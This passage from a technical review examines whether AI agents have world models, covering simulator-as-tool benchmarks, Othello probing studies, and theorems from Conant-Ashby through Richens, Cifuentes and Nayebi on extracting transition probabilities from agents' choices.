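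Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let people and models learn the rules of 43 small grid worlds by experimenting for as long as they liked. In one of the three types of test that followed, people and models saw a sequence of frames with some areas hidden and had to work out what the hidden part of the last frame contained. Across the whole benchmark, 517 people substantially outperformed five frontier models. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in how people and models explored and updated their beliefs.

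The hidden-frame test comes close to testing prediction with missing input, but the agent does not have to act while part of the view is hidden, and the visible part may give clues about the rest.

None of these experiments isolates prediction in an agent that is still acting while its observations are missing. The bath test could do so if the agent first watched baths fill at different speeds, then had to decide when to go back with a clock but no view of the bath. Researchers should ask for the water level in only some of the runs, because the question itself might prompt a prediction the agent would not otherwise make.

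### Agents with a simulator to consult

Engineers could supply forecasts to language-model agents that lack their own. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), using nine models that process both images and text. The agents' tasks were to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate rooms, move objects with a robot arm and push boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Before acting, the agents could try an action in a copy of the environment, so the forecasts were accurate.

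Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator, by 4 to 8 percentage points, though the largest loss in the paper's abstract is 5%. One model's score stayed the same, GPT-5 mini gained 2 points and GPT-5 gained 1. GPT-5 improved more on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%. A wrong step there ends the game, so a forecast is especially valuable. The usage rates in the paper imply 64 games, so this would be a gain of about eight games.

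This is partly because many models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 used it in 21% of games. But Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every game, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. When Qian and colleagues required the agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell further.

They conclude that the agents had trouble deciding what to simulate, interpreting the result and turning it into action. Agents often looped or kept revising their plans, and tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than compare several options. Agents succeeded less often in games with more simulator calls, though difficult games would probably cause both more calls and more failures.

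Simulated outcomes went into the same record as real observations. This may have added to the trouble, because an agent that reread its record had to keep track of which events had really happened.

The study shows that an agent can have accurate forecasts and still act badly. A language-model agent that fails without observations may therefore have a usable world model but use it poorly. The study does not show how useful a simulator would be when observations are missing, because these agents had observations throughout.

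### Are their world models only fragments?

In *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (October 2026), Upreti, Sypherd and Belle argued that current language-model agents have only "implicit, fragmented" world models. Facts about the world are in the network's weights, descriptions of tools are in the prompt, and other information is in databases and control code. An agent learns how its environment responds mostly from tool replies as they arrive. Upreti and colleagues think these agents largely lack a model of cause and effect.

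They argue that this makes an agent's beliefs hard to inspect and update. For instance, an agent may paraphrase a tool reply that contradicts its earlier beliefs until the two seem to agree. They predict that agents with explicit, well-maintained world models would be more consistent and adapt better, even if they completed the same number of tasks. The paper is conceptual and does not test this.

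Their description fits the failures in ServiceNow and ALFWorld, but a world model that is scattered and hard to inspect may still support predictions. Researchers may be able to recover it from the agent's internal activity, or even from its choices alone. Zhang and colleagues found that language models scored slightly lower when asked to write out a map before answering questions. They infer that the models' internal beliefs are richer than the maps they write. That is plausible, but the models might also have made errors in the maps and then relied on those errors.

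The best-known evidence from probes is older and comes from networks that played Othello. These networks are sequence models, like language models, but they learned from lists of moves. They never saw a board, so they had to work out the effect of each move to know which squares were occupied. When researchers edited a network's internal representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to match the edited position. An implicit world model can therefore be coherent enough to guide predictions, even if the network also uses rules of thumb.

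Othello is a much easier case than an office system or a changing home. It has a few fixed rules, and the network received every move, so it never had to predict an unreported change to the board. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies a similar question in language-model agents by estimating what an agent believes about its state and comparing this with its actions. But that agent sees the whole grid at every step, so it also never has to predict a change it cannot see.

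## Proofs that capable agents contain a world model

Experiments on particular agents can't rule out that another agent works differently. A proof could settle this by showing that any agent that performs well enough must have a world model, whatever its design or training. Researchers have offered such proofs since 1970. How much each proof shows depends on its definitions of good performance and of a world model.

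### Two theorems from control theory

In 1970, Conant and Ashby published a paper whose title states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator responds to a changing system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

Conant and Ashby's theorem is narrower than its title suggests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that it covers only regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. Suppose two heater settings work equally well in cold weather. A regulator that alternates between them is as good as any, but one that always picks the same setting is simpler, and its response depends only on the state of the system. Conant and Ashby count this mapping from states to responses as a model.

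By that standard, a regulator that always does the same thing can also be a model. If leaving the heater off is best in all weather, "always off" qualifies. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *General agents contain world models* and don't accept such a mapping as meaningful evidence of a model. The theorem also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, according to *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), so it doesn't cover missing observations.

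People still cite the title as if it stated the theorem. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which disputes an argument for machine consciousness, accepts that regulation requires an internal model and gives a thermostat as an example. But a simple thermostat only compares the current temperature with a setting, so it can't estimate the temperature ten minutes after its sensor fails.

Virgo and colleagues prove a broader version. Whenever an agent keeps itself or its environment within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about the environment that change consistently with its sensor input. However, these beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation and may be trivial, so the theorem also covers robots that do their tasks with no apparent model.

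The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976, is more relevant to blackouts. Suppose a machine vibrates five times a second, and a controller has to cancel the vibration completely, even if the machine differs slightly from its specifications. Under the principle, if the system is linear, the controller must contain something that generates the same kind of signal, in this case an oscillator with the same frequency. Once the vibration is gone, the controller's error signal is zero, but the controller still has to produce the cancelling force.

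If the sensor then failed and kept reading zero, the controller could keep canceling the vibration as long as the vibration didn't change, which is a simple form of prediction without observations. But the principle applies only to controllers that cancel the disturbance perfectly, and it requires them to model only the disturbance. It therefore doesn't show that every successful agent has a model of its world.

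### Offering the agent a choice of goals

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as a table that gives the approximate probability of each next state for each state and action. Anyone with this table can calculate how the environment will change under any series of actions.

The proofs assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed rules, where the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always observes the true state. It receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it.

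A goal consists of one or more sub-goals in order, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent is near-optimal up to a given depth if, for every goal of at most that depth,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

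where δ is the largest allowed shortfall. With δ = 0.2, an agent has to achieve a goal at least 72% of the time if the best possible agent achieves it 90% of the time.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know the probability p that a certain action in state s leads to state s′. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two alternatives. In both, the agent has to go to s and take the action n times, and each try that leads to s′ counts as a success. The agent's first move shows which alternative it has chosen. If that move is A, the agent must get at most k successes, and if it is B, more than k.

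The agent can always return to s for another try, since there is no time limit. It can't influence how the tries turn out, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. An optimal agent therefore chooses the likelier alternative, which is "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large. It switches at about the median number of successes, which is close to np, so dividing the switch point by n gives an estimate of p.

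Each try involves two sub-goals, and the first move adds one more, so n tries require a depth of d = 2n + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((d − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate becomes more accurate as the agent can handle deeper goals, even if it often fails at them. For p = 0.5, if an agent succeeded only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the estimate would be within 0.05 of p at a depth of about 2,000.

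The agent's world model may still be inaccurate for rare events. With 20 tries and δ = 0.2, the bound allows an estimate of up to 3.5% for an event whose true probability is 1%.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action need not know the probabilities of each action's outcomes. It only has to know which action is best. For example, if every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, and no one could infer those probabilities from the agent's choices.

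### An experiment with a model already inside

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount. They estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices, using a simpler procedure that compares a run of successes with a run of failures.

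With goals based on runs of up to 10, the average error fell from 0.171 for the least trained agents to 0.066 for the most trained. With runs of up to 600, it fell from 0.155 to 0.031. Longer runs therefore reduced the error only slightly for agents that had seen little of the environment. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so 500 steps provide only about five examples of each.

Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption that the agent is near-optimal on every goal. The method still worked well when the agent did well on average.

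However, the researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training data and used them to calculate its choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but not what it would find in a network trained only on reward. The agents also never had to act without observations.

### Agents that choose at random

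The proof assumes that an agent always makes the same choice in the same situation. An agent that randomises might avoid learning the probabilities, since randomised methods can often solve a problem with less understanding of it than deterministic ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that such an agent's choices still reveal the probabilities, though less accurately. In this proof, the experimenter records how often the agent chooses each alternative and looks for the point where its preference changes.

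In one example, the true probability is 0.35, with 20 tries and δ = 0.2. The table shows the chance of success for each alternative near the switch point.

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | What the agent has to prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | 0.755 | more than k |
| 6 | 0.417 | 0.583 | either |
| 7 | 0.601 | 0.399 | either |
| 8 | 0.762 | 0.238 | at most k |

With δ = 0.2, the agent has to favour the better alternative only when that alternative's chance of success is above 0.625. The two chances always add up to 1, so an agent that chooses by tossing a coin succeeds half of the time. If the better alternative has a 0.625 chance, 0.5 is exactly 80% of the best possible result, the lowest share allowed.

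In the example that Cifuentes plots, the agent last prefers "more than k" at k = 6, so the estimate is 6/20 = 0.30. A switch point of 5 or 7 would have given 0.25 or 0.35, but δ = 0.2 rules those out for an agent that doesn't randomise. At k = 6, "more than 6" has a 0.583 chance of success and "at most 6" has a 0.417 chance. The agent needs at least 0.8 × 0.583 = 0.467, so it has to choose "more than 6". By the same calculation, it has to choose "at most 7" at k = 7.

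Cifuentes's general bound on the error is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p)L / n] + 2L / 3n + 1 / n

where L = ln[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]. Here L = ln(1.6 / 0.6) ≈ 0.98, and the three terms are 0.149, 0.033 and 0.050. They add up to about 0.23, while the actual error is 0.05. For an agent that doesn't randomise, Richens and colleagues' bound would be 0.12.

To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 here, the experimenter would need about 240 tries. The agent would have to be near-optimal on goals with about 480 sub-goals, which would be hard for any existing agent.

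The proof requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that chooses by tossing a coin has a shortfall of at most 0.5 on every one of these goals, and no world model can be recovered from its choices.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that doesn't randomise. The experimenter can ask it to choose between one success and several failures in a row. If the probability of success, p, is 0.35, the probability of two failures in a row is 0.65² ≈ 0.42 and that of three is 0.65³ ≈ 0.27. An optimal agent therefore prefers two failures to one success, but one success to three failures. From these two choices, the experimenter can infer that p lies between 0.318 and 0.382.

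### Knowing the odds without seeing anything

Cifuentes's other main theorem extends the result to partially observable environments, with the same error bound. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. But the goals in the proof don't require the agent to follow the world in a complete blackout, so the theorem doesn't prove that a capable agent can.

The goals concern the true states, whether or not the agent can observe them. An agent that moves at random will eventually reach every state and try every action there, so it can reach s without knowing where it is. With no time limit, moving at random is an optimal way to carry out the n tries. The agent only has to think before its first move, when it must use its knowledge of p to calculate whether more than k successes are likely. It never has to estimate its position, and it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has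 done so.

In the corridor example, such an agent might know that a step succeeds with probability 0.9 but be unable to work out that it is probably at cell 9 after ten blind steps. The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent learned p. If the agent could never observe the states, it would have to learn p from something else, such as a reward for each goal it achieved.

Cifuentes discusses two changes that could make the result fail. One is to define goals over observations instead of true states, in which case an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. For instance, if every state looks the same, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, so its choices carry no information about the transition probabilities.

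A time penalty might also make the theorem false. Random movement would no longer be optimal, because the agent would have to get back to s quickly. Without useful observations, it would probably have to keep track of its position to do that. So Cifuentes has no proof for the version of the task that demands prediction during a blackout.

### Bets that require memory

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves a different kind of result for agents with incomplete observations. Before acting, the agent bets on whether a given series of actions will lead to a certain observation. In the corridor, it might bet on whether it will see a doorway after ten steps forward. Nayebi requires the agent to do well only on average, which is more realistic than requiring it to do well on every goal.

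Nayebi explains that these bets don't generally reveal the transition probabilities between hidden states, because environments with different rules can produce the same observations. Cifuentes avoids this problem by using goals about the true states.

To bet well, however, an agent needs a memory that distinguishes between histories that call for different bets. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. If the agent's memory is the same in both cases, it has to place the same bet. If it always bets on the event, it wins 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, while the right bets would win 90% in both. As a fraction of the best win rate, its shortfall is 0 in the first case and 0.89 in the second, an average of 0.44. Randomising its bets would not reduce that average.

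Fan and Obst used the same reasoning when they paired their air hockey shots. Nayebi's theorem shows that a successful defender's memory must differ between the two shots of a pair, but not that the defender updates an estimate of the puck's position while the puck is hidden.

By definition, an agent that bets well on the result of ten actions can in some sense predict ten steps ahead. The theorem doesn't show that an agent trained to defend a goal would be good at these bets. Nayebi accepts that an agent need not preserve differences that its tasks never test.

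### Agents with a single task

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find the goals in Richens and colleagues' proof unnatural. They ask instead how much an agent's choices reveal about a fully observed environment if the agent maximises a single reward. Assuming that all environments are equally likely beforehand, they show that an optimal policy carries exactly

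n log₂ m bits

of information about an environment with n states and m actions.

For 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, which is also the amount of information needed to record which action the agent takes in each state. A full world model would need a probability distribution for each of the 100 state-action pairs, so the policy provides less than half a bit for each.

Many of the agents in the earlier experiments had a single task, such as driving around a track or balancing a pole. A pole-balancing controller can work even if its designer had the direction of gravity wrong. Wijmans and colleagues' blind navigators could head for any point in a house, but each goal had only one sub-goal. For such goals, Richens and colleagues' bound is too loose to be informative.

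An agent might also have a model that covers only what it normally does. In *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026) distinguish a model of how the environment responds to any series of actions from a model of the interaction that actually occurs. In their example, a hidden switch is on or off. One action resets it at random, and the other leaves it alone. After each action, the agent receives a noisy reading of the switch.

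If the agent might leave the switch alone for any length of time, the readings can lead to infinitely many beliefs about the switch. But if the agent always resets the switch after leaving it alone once or twice, only a few beliefs occur. A small model of this routine would predict the interaction perfectly, but the model could fail if the agent had to leave the switch alone for longer. A long blackout could similarly put an agent in situations its model doesn't cover.

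### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues' paper appeared in the conference proceedings as *General agents need world models*. Its later title, *General agents contain world models*, fits the proof better. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

An agent can pass the test without calculating anything. In Cifuentes's example, k ranges from 0 to 20, so the agent could store the right choice for each of the 21 values, with "more than k" up to 6 and "at most k" from 7 on. An experimenter would get the same estimate of 0.30 from this list. The forum post *what environment properties select agents for world modeling* calls agents that work this way "glorified look-up tables". Such an agent could not combine its stored choices into a forecast of where it will be after ten steps.

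The experimenter, not the agent, finds the switch point for each transition, converts it into a probability and combines the results. Probes raise the same problem, because they can also do a calculation that the agent never does.

The extracted model may also differ from what the agent knows. The blog post *Turns out general agents contain world models* gives the example of a gambler who can bet that a ten-sided die will show 1, for a payout of $50, or that it won't, for a smaller payout. If the gambler switches to the second bet when it pays $10, then (1 − p) × 10 = 50p, which implies that the gambler puts p, the chance of a 1, at one in six. But the gambler may know that the chance is one in ten and choose bets by a rule of thumb. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss knowledge that an agent fails to act on, for instance because it plans badly.

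Extracting a world model from an agent's behaviour also takes many queries. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists such extraction as an open problem and notes that the method behind an earlier theorem, on causal models, assumes unlimited exact queries.

Richens and colleagues have a good reply to the objection that the model exists only in the experimenter's calculation. They point out that the agent's choices depend on its internal activity, so any information in those choices must be encoded somewhere in the agent. Researchers therefore have a reason to look for a model inside a sufficiently general agent, even if early probes find nothing.

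The agent's reply doesn't show what form the information takes. Each reply is a single choice, and an experimenter needs several to estimate one probability. The agent may never represent that probability explicitly. The information could be spread across its connections and affect its behaviour only when someone gives it a suitable goal.

Very general agents are less likely to rely on a stored list of answers, because there are so many possible goals. Cifuentes's formula gives about 2²⁵⁶ goals for just two states, two actions and a depth of two. No network could store a separate answer for each, so an agent that did well on all of them would have to calculate its answers, and transition probabilities would be an obvious basis for the calculation. But the proofs rely on much smaller sets of goals. Richens and colleagues need only n goals for each transition probability, few enough for an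 agent to memorise the answers.

Even an agent that calculates with transition probabilities may fail in a blackout. Richens and colleagues' theorem assumes that the agent receives the true state at every step, so it doesn't limit how badly the agent may respond to a blank input. Raffin and colleagues' walking robots failed when a sensor they didn't need suddenly read zero, and an agent with a perfect world model could fail for the same reason.

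An engineer could still extract the model and use it to predict what the agent can't see. In a version of the corridor where the agent can also walk back, the engineer could estimate the 0.9 chance of a successful step to within about 0.18, given 20 tries and a shortfall of 0.2. After ten blind steps, the engineer's forecast could be up to 1.8 cells short of the true average, even if the agent had stopped at cell 0.
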